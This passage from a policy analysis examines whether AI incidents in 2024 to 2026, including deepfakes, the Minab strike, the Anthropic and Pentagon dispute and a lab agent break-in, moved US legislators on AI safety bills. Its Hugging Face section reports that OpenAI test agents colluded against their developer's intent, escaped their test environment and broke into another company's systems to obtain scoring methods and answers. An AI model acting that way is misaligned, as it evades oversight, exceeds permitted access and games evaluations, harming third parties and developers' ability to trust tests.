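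In September 2023, before either incident, Klobuchar, Hawley and two other senators, one from each party, proposed a bill to ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The Senate Rules Committee approved it 9 to 2 in May 2024. On July 31, days after the Harris video spread, Republican Sen. Bill Hagerty of Tennessee blocked Klobuchar's attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, citing free speech. One senator's objection is poor evidence that other Republicans had turned against the bill.

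### Do voters excuse their own party?

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested how people assign blame when a party's candidates use AI deceptively. In late June 2024 they recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents from an online panel. They randomly assigned people in each group to read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, to read about such use by Republican candidates, or to read nothing. They then asked whether such use broke campaign norms, how favorably participants saw each party, and what rules they wanted for AI.

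Jungherr and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans reported a stronger sense of broken norms after reading about their own party's deceptive use of AI. The researchers had expected people to discount their own side's conduct, as absorption would require, but partisans mostly did not. They still liked their party as much as before, and opponents and independents did not lower their ratings of the accused party either. Voters' disapproval therefore gives a party little reason to stop using deceptive AI.

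The effect on support for regulation was larger. Among people who had read nothing, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats wanted an immediate, temporary ban on building and using powerful AI systems. Democrats' support rose significantly after they read about deception, whichever party had committed it. In a separate experiment with 1,985 Americans, 38 percent of those who had read about AI deception in campaigns supported a halt, compared with 29 percent of those who had read nothing.

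These results count against a simple version of the absorption theory. Republican voters initially favored tighter restrictions than Democratic voters did, contrary to the pattern in Congress, and Democrats moved toward them. A deceptive campaign can evidently make people want limits on AI in general, even when their own side ran it.

The experiment leaves out much of what happens in a real controversy, though. Participants read short descriptions, with no party leader telling them that the video was a joke or that the critics were censors. In the Danish study by Bisgaard and Slothuus, messages from party leaders moved each party's voters. The party experiment also used online panels that were not meant to be representative, so it is a weak basis for estimating how many Republicans want AI halted. And respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a sweeping pause in a survey, so their answers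 are little evidence of support for a particular bill.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the U.S.-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard base in the Iranian town of Minab. The Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 165, many of them children. Other counts run from about 150 to 175. Within a week, Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found U.S. forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Erfan (2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*), writing in a newsletter openly hostile to Trump, the president had publicly blamed Iran before the inquiry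 was close to finished.

AI certainly had a part in the campaign. The military selected targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyzes intelligence and helps officers choose what to hit. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that U.S. and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with its help. The military also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that day.

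AI's role in the strike is disputed. The school's site had been part of the Guard's compound until 2016 at the latest, and the targeting data was out of date. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) quotes Kevin Baker, a technology scholar who assigns much more responsibility to Maven and the officials behind it than to Claude. In Baker's view, people failed to update a database, and others "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

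An internal Pentagon review reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists all three, so its headline overstates the review's findings. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

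Because the strike had several possible causes, legislators could condemn it without taking a position on AI. In June, senators of both parties wrote a penalty into the annual defense bill that would bar Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from spending more than a quarter of his office's travel money until he handed over the Minab investigation and several others about strikes in Yemen. The senators also wanted video of attacks on alleged drug boats near Venezuela. They treated Minab as one of several cases of civilian harm and secrecy, and the usual explanation for the strike at the time was old intelligence.

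The Republicans who backed this provision were confronting their own administration over a wartime failure, which the absorption theory would not predict. In July, Democrats led by Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York separately demanded that the Pentagon release its findings within a week. The Pentagon had not published them by late November.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A quarrel over military AI had begun days before the war. Anthropic, which signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On February 26, Amodei refused, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media, and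 he and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security. The administration then designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

Trump's use of the word "woke" connects this dispute to the Gemini images. Restrictions on autonomous weapons are unrelated to how an image generator depicts the race of Vikings, but "woke" could now describe any limit that a company placed on its model.

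Democrats sided with Anthropic almost immediately. Sen. Mark Warner said he was "deeply disturbed" by reports that the Pentagon was bullying an American company. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Markey's office (2026) called the threats a "chilling abuse of government power". Rep. Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, spoke of a "flashing red siren" and said the administration wanted to use AI to spy on Americans without a warrant. Briefly's *Democrats drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* reports bipartisan criticism of the designation but names no Republican.

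The dispute went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found one supply chain risk designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Republican presidents had appointed all three appeals judges, including the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

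These positions are weak evidence of either party's views on AI safety legislation. Democrats were defending a company's freedom to set its own limits, which is nearly the opposite of having Congress set them. A Republican could want mandatory tests for frontier models and still think that a contractor should not decide how the military fights. But the quarrel gave Republicans loyal to Trump a reason to distrust Anthropic, one of the few large developers to have endorsed a frontier safety law.

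### What changed in Congress

The first legislative responses came from Democrats. Rep. Sam Liccardo of California planned an amendment that would have stopped federal agencies from punishing AI companies over such disputes, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). A House committee voted down an amendment on the subject, and one opponent argued that Congress had not "even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. This was an objection to acting quickly and doesn't show what the member thought of the dispute.

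In March, Sen. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced a bill to ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over any action by an autonomous weapon and require records of how the military selects targets. Mark Kelly of Arizona and Gillibrand also proposed bills, as did Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, working together. All of these senators are Democrats. A 2023 proposal to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions had at least one Republican sponsor, Rep. Ken Buck of Colorado, who has since left Congress.

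The pattern fits absorption until June, when the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted a text that largely follows the Reed–Coons bill, with substantial parts of Kelly's, into its draft of the defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), military AI systems would need a way for operators to intervene or shut them down, realistic testing, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses, and AI could not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

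Republicans accepted this days after Trump told the Pentagon on June 5 to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The committee's text would put the existing directive's main principle into law, which would limit what the Pentagon could change.

Those Republicans' concessions appear limited. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" was already Pentagon policy, and the bill also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its protections against surveillance of Americans are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals, and it omits Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The two parties also write the defense bill together every year, so the majority has reason to accept some of the minority's ideas. Even so, the failure database and the rules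 on records add to the old policy.

There was no recorded vote on the AI text alone. The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9, and Kelly voted against it even though it included his own provision, citing the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's conduct of the war. A party gap calculated from that vote would reflect opinions on Iran and military spending as much as on AI.

The House acted similarly, but with less cooperation between the parties. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, its Armed Services Committee proposed extending the limits on autonomous weapons to AI that selects targets or plans missions. This is arguably closer to what went wrong in Minab, because a rule about weapons that fire on their own would not cover software that helps people decide where to fire. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the committee passed its bill 44 to 12, with only Democrats voting against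 it, and settled most amendments along party lines. The full House passed the bill in July, again mainly along party lines.

The tests, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms in the Senate text resemble the duties that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act proposed for frontier developers. But they bind the Pentagon, and there is little sign that support for them spread to rules for companies. Between the Minab strike and June, Hawley's evaluation bill gained only one Republican supporter, Blackburn, whose wider negotiations over AI rules may explain her support.

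Even the military provisions had not become law by early December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Thune wanted to attach the defense bill to a spending measure before government funding ran out on December 11. Senate Republicans were reportedly becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran, but it was unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept it.

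## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Neither Republicans nor Democrats had anyone to defend in the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI agents belonged to OpenAI, the victim was another technology company, and no candidate or official was involved. The event was sudden, and OpenAI called it "unprecedented", so it fits the definition of a focusing event well. If an AI incident can bring Republicans to support duties on frontier developers, this one should have had a good chance of doing so.

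OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some of its usual safeguards deliberately left off. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's solutions. They also used a small number of accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it in mid-July. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

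Researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test and, to a lesser extent, to steal the answers.

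The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The counts may therefore be somewhat off, but OpenAI accepts the main point, that its agents attacked another company during a test.

### One new bill and two older ones

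On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. In some emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Moran as saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", as long as people can still control it.

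A company without a working shutdown mechanism could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could face up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents to the department within 15 days.

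However, the bill's text fits the break-in poorly. A reportable incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws), and the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company would have had nothing to report. A regulator could answer that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, and that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not a prototype.

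Sponsors writing a bill about the break-in would probably have settled that question. It seems more likely that Lieu and Moran had much of the text ready and that the break-in affected when they introduced it. The main idea was older, since California's SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability two years earlier.

On the same day, Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act, which would impose a broader set of duties on frontier developers. It grew out of the June draft that the House Democrats' AI commission had rejected.

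The two House bills also conflict, so Congress could hardly pass both as written. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary of Commerce the only federal official who could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to Homeland Security.

The third bill, S. 2938, is Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal for mandatory federal evaluations, which the Energy Department would run. Its text, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), dates from September 29, 2025, more than nine months before the break-in. Legisletter lists a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Blackburn cosponsored the bill in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) noted that she chaired a subcommittee and might have enough influence to get the bill considered, though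 industry opposition could still stop it.

In a September 2026 letter, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" had removed any doubt about what such agents could do to the country's cyber infrastructure (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The word "swarms" probably comes partly from the METR investigation. In July, Hugging Face had attributed the attack to a single autonomous agent, and Wijk and colleagues published their count of 700 on August 26. The evidence emerged slowly and made the incident more useful to legislators who already had a bill.

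| Bill | When it began | Republicans behind it before the break-in | Republicans behind it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | July 2026 | – | Moran |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | June 2026, as part of a longer draft | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | The same three, as of September 9 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 2025 | Hawley, Blackburn | Hawley asked for a vote in September |

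The September letter came from the two original sponsors of S. 2938, so it is evidence of their persistence but adds nobody to the list. It came eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but only about a week after employees of AI laboratories publicly warned about their own products. Solender credits those warnings with giving "new life" to the existing bills. The senators cited the break-in, but the warnings may better explain the letter's timing.

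Hawley also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate the company's role in the incident, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). In the letter, he called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and asked 16 questions, with answers due by October 1. The break-in influenced the agenda by prompting a Republican senator to pursue an investigation, but this does not mark a change of side, because Hawley had already wanted mandatory evaluations for a year.

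### Party leaders and the White House

Republican leaders did not take up any of the three bills. On September 13 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and a day later Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, according to Solender. Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Both men were responding to the laboratory employees' warnings at least as much as to the break-in, but neither suggested that the break-in had changed his mind.

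The administration had acted more forcefully before the break-in. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so everyone lost access until the department lifted the controls later that month, as Roll Call reports.

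After the break-in, the White House continued the voluntary reviews that Trump had ordered on June 2. In August it shared an outline of the review process with a few technology companies but did not publish it. More than two dozen AI safety advocates, from the left and the right, asked for the details, LaCasse writes. Trump's officials had therefore become more interested in frontier models before July, and in September they still had not asked Congress for mandatory rules.

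*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the change in the administration's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. If that is right, a demonstration of what a model could do mattered more than an actual attack, at least to the White House.

Democratic leaders gave AI more attention. Lieu and Rep. Bill Foster of Illinois pushed for the House to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if Democrats won the chamber. Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries was reportedly open to the idea. The likely obstacle was other Democrats on committees that already oversee AI, who might not want to share jurisdiction. On September 16, Trahan's office announced that Trahan and Don Beyer were leading a bipartisan appeal to House leaders (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

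### Three versions of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is useful because there are versions from before the break-in, just after it, and after the election. If the incident changed what the bill's sponsors were willing to support, the July text should differ from the June draft in ways related to the break-in.

The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long and covered many subjects besides frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan released it with Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California and Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, according to Roll Call (2026). The July bill had the same six sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed only those six in early September, when the bill was in committee.

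Most of the July text must also have existed before OpenAI's disclosure. Trahan's office dated its summary July 21, the day of the disclosure, and U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the next morning. The official summary of the June draft, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, already includes definitions of a critical safety incident and of the independent organizations that would check developers' work.

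*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) describes the July bill, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All developers of such models would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, and the very largest would have to hire an independent organization to assess their risks continuously. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would cover a model's development, release and internal use, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

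The power over internal use is relevant to the break-in because OpenAI's agents were running inside the company. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and nobody has attributed harm on that scale to the break-in. OpenAI might have had to report it as a loss of control, which the summary lists among critical safety incidents. The summary also lists a model deceiving its developer, but only "outside a designed evaluation", so the July bill had an exception for testing much like the one in the Kill Switch Act.

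The sponsors said little about the incident when they introduced the bill. Houchin was the only one of the six to mention it in their joint announcement, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. She called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Subramanyam spoke of a "four-alarm fire" without naming its cause. Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society groups for the improvements since June.

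Peters's explanation fits the main change from the June draft to the July bill, which concerned preemption. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance* summarizes a law firm's July 6 analysis, which found that Democrats thought the June draft's three-year limit on state laws went too far, while many Republicans and companies thought it did not go far enough. The July bill barred new state duties only on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.

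Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that preemption would start immediately, although the federal system of outside checks would take years to set up, and that the new clause had no end date. ARI did praise the Kill Switch Act. So even after the break-in, supporters of strict rules were still arguing over state laws, as they had been in June.

Trahan conceded that point on November 19, sixteen days after the election. Targeted News Service carried the opening of the press release, which describes "her updated" act and says the full text will follow. The July bill set a uniform national standard, but the revision would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal rules do and would displace only weaker ones. The revision also requires developers to report near misses, includes deception of developers, which the July version already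 covered in part, and permits corrective orders.

The election explains the change on state laws better than the break-in does. Critics had demanded the change in June, when Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Trahan kept the ceiling in July, while OpenAI's disclosure was in the news, and dropped it after her party won the House. Lieu had told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that he would reject any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18, and Trahan's revision came the next day.

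The break-in better explains the rule on near misses. It was a serious failure that stayed far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, and a duty to report near misses would presumably cover such cases. But other AI incidents and the September warnings also came between the two versions, so the break-in may be only one of several reasons for the rule. Much also depends on whether the final text keeps the exception for designed evaluations.

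Trahan herself emphasizes the voters. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), published on December 1, argues that they backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. As an author of the bill, Trahan has reason to read the election as support for it, so the essay is better evidence of her strategy than of why people voted as they did.

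The new version could drive away the bill's Republican sponsors. Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin had sponsored a uniform national standard, and Franklin had praised the July bill for cutting "unnecessary federal red tape". Many in their party wanted broader preemption than even the June draft offered. If the three decline to sponsor the final text, the FRONTIER Act will be more partisan after the incident than it was before.

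### How far the break-in moved Republicans

None of the three bills had come to a vote by late November, so the parties' votes can't be compared, and the sponsorships show little change in support. Of the four Republicans who introduced the two House bills, only Moran had not already backed the June draft. The break-in may have persuaded him, but the timing of his sponsorship doesn't establish that it did.

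There is more evidence of an agenda effect. Within two months of the break-in, legislators had introduced two bills, asked for a vote on a third and begun an inquiry into OpenAI. However, activity had been growing before July. In June, *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, described "an unusually active few weeks for AI safety policy" after a new bill passed in Illinois and Trump signed his executive order. Some of what followed the break-in would have happened without it, almost certainly including the FRONTIER Act.

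Hugging Face and OpenAI both responded with positions close to those they held before July, which suggests that the incident did little to change their views. Both positions may still be right. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is sharing open models, said the incident "proves a point we've long believed", that companies should work on AI safety openly and together. OpenAI, which sells models to security teams, concluded that defenders need to use advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

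The pattern is less clear among politicians. Johnson and Trump mostly argued about innovation and rejected the wider fear of AI. They didn't offer a competing account of what had happened at Hugging Face, such as that the companies had contained the break-in without a new law. That could leave them freer to change position later than if they had publicly committed to one.

The break-in also had no victims pressing Johnson for a vote, whereas bereaved parents had swayed senators on chatbots. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and Delangue publicly thanked OpenAI for the collaboration.

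Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends in January, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it dies there, he can reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control. A successful vote in 2027 would be weak evidence about the effect of the break-in, because Democrats will choose the committee chairs and the bills that reach the floor. The number of Republicans who vote for it would be more informative, particularly if they included members who had opposed federal duties on developers before July 2026.

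### The states after July

State legislatures had less opportunity to respond than Congress. Most finish their regular sessions by early summer, and Illinois had already passed its frontier AI bill, SB 315, in May. California's legislature was still in session in August, and by mid-September Governor Newsom had signed two more AI safety bills. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and aims to keep unregistered firms from selling audits.

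Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, so these too were older proposals that became law after the incident. Neither requires a kill switch, as LaCasse notes. The state did not revive the shutdown requirement that Newsom vetoed in 2024, even after agents escaped from a test by a California company.

The two laws also provide little evidence about Republicans. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers of California's legislature and can pass such bills without Republican votes. The Republican-led states that had considered AI rules had almost no chance to respond quickly, because Utah's session had ended in March and Texas holds no regular session in even-numbered years. Both legislatures meet again in January 2027. If Utah's Republicans then pass a requirement for safety plans like the one in Doug Fiefia's failed bill, it will be better evidence of a change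 than anything California did.

California also sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Democrats hold every statewide office in California, so the suit, like the two laws, needed no Republican support. It could still affect the debate in Congress. If a court finds OpenAI liable, opponents of new legislation can argue that existing law is enough. If the state loses, supporters can cite the ruling as evidence of a specific gap in existing law.

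## The September 2026 warnings from AI laboratories and the stalled Senate bill

In early September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" by about 2030. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that the warning had jolted some members of Congress, who were not yet back in Washington. Within about a week, several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken publicly about the risks their companies' products pose to humanity's survival.

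Around September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow the race to build more capable models. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) lists leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among those also calling for restraint. Amodei had phoned Senate Majority Leader John Thune beforehand to discuss AI safety.

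These warnings described a harm that had not happened, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier. Nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, but people judge a forecast partly by who makes it and why. Laboratory employees are unusually credible in one respect, because their warnings could hurt the industry that employs them. But a large company that asks for regulation may hope for rules that burden its smaller rivals. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in February, so his supporters already had a reason to distrust Amodei.

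### A Senate bill older than the warnings

Amy Klobuchar, Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the bill with the best chance of passing. According to Gold's article, on which LaCasse relies, the bill was already in progress when the Anthropic researcher resigned, so the dates do not support LaCasse's claim that the resignation largely motivated it. Thune and Klobuchar had advanced a similar bill out of committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cruz had also cancelled a committee markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

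The resignation therefore gave the senators a stronger argument for finishing their bill, but did not bring them together. Thune was already willing to put some duties on AI companies before September, so his part in the talks does not count as switching sides.

### The talks, week by week

On September 10, Gold's sources said the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week, and that no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027. Klobuchar said "we need to act now and not wait." Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now," and the company wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

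The optimism was brief. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already raised concerns on X on September 9. Two days later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go.

The senators had not published a text, but Senate aides and others described parts of the bill to Reuters on September 11. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes their account. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care covering catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators were considering letting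 the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions.

A power to block releases would go well beyond California's SB 53. However, Cruz said the bill addressed catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". The researcher and the other employees had warned of broader risks, and a bill limited to those two threats might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either.

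By September 15 the senators sounded less hopeful. Thune said he would see whether the bill "gets any traction", and Cruz said the question was whether the parties could agree. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

On September 23 Thune described a milder bill than the one in the Reuters account. Companies would have to report serious risks from frontier models and plan how to address them, but testing before release would be voluntary. Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, adds that Klobuchar was seeking more Democratic cosponsors, including Cantwell and Chris Coons. It is unclear whether the draft still let the government block a release.

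The senators' public statements show four main disagreements:

| Issue | Republican negotiators | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies may opt in (Thune) | Testing should be mandatory |
| Who checks a model | "Independent judges" should have a role (Cruz) | Government experts should help verify and test models (Klobuchar) |
| New federal rules | Rulemaking power could make the executive too strong (Thune) | The Commerce Department should be able to write AI rules (Cantwell) |
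| State laws | Federal standards must address the "patchwork" of state laws (Cruz) | No preemption if the federal standard is too weak (Cantwell) |

The senators disagreed about the design of the law, as Gavin Newsom and Scott Wiener had over SB 1047, and none of their disagreements depended on whether the warnings were true. Thune told Axios, "I do think that the threats are real", though he also complained of "fear mongering".

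Cantwell was not part of the negotiations in mid-September, but her views still mattered. Republicans could have approved a bill in committee alone, but they would have needed at least seven Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster on the floor. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz explained that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

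### Trump, Sacks and Johnson

Trump rejected the warnings. On September 13, during a visit to Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen". The next day, on social media, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and likened it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. In another post he said AI needed only a strong and smart president to control it, and the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

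After the July break-in, neither Trump nor Mike Johnson had offered a competing account of what happened. In September Trump did offer one, portraying the warnings as another attack on him. This is close to absorption, since he used a new event to support what he already believed. His point about existing legal powers is a more ordinary objection, and a senator could accept it without dismissing the danger.

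David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really think development is moving too fast, they can slow down on their own without using Washington to hold back their competitors. Some of Trump's other allies, including venture capitalists, suspected that the leading laboratories were issuing warnings to get rules that favored themselves.

Sacks's argument is a reasonable test of sincerity but less convincing as a policy, because a company that slows down alone may let a less cautious rival take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate comes from a model and could be far off,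 but it suggests that one company can do little by itself.

Johnson took much the same position as Sacks. On September 15 he said that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. He had told NBC two days earlier that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it did not yet understand. As a first step he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main laboratories to meet.

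Johnson had some reason to be cautious, since Congress had no agreed text and the senators could not settle who should test a model. But his argument about China also undermines the case for self-regulation. If the United States would lose ground to China by slowing down unilaterally, a company that did the same would lose ground to its rivals.

### Democratic urgency and the proposed ban

Democrats agreed that Congress should act quickly but had not agreed on what it should do. Hakeem Jeffries called a meeting of House Democrats for September 15 to discuss their options, and former President Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

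Democrats' proposals varied widely. Sen. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power, and Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland pressed OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. Rep. Ro Khanna of California called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Jeffries cited Lori Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act, although some Democrats opposed its limits on state laws.

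Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar proposed the strictest measure, a bill that would ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pause advanced AI development. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to the magazine Reason (November 2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

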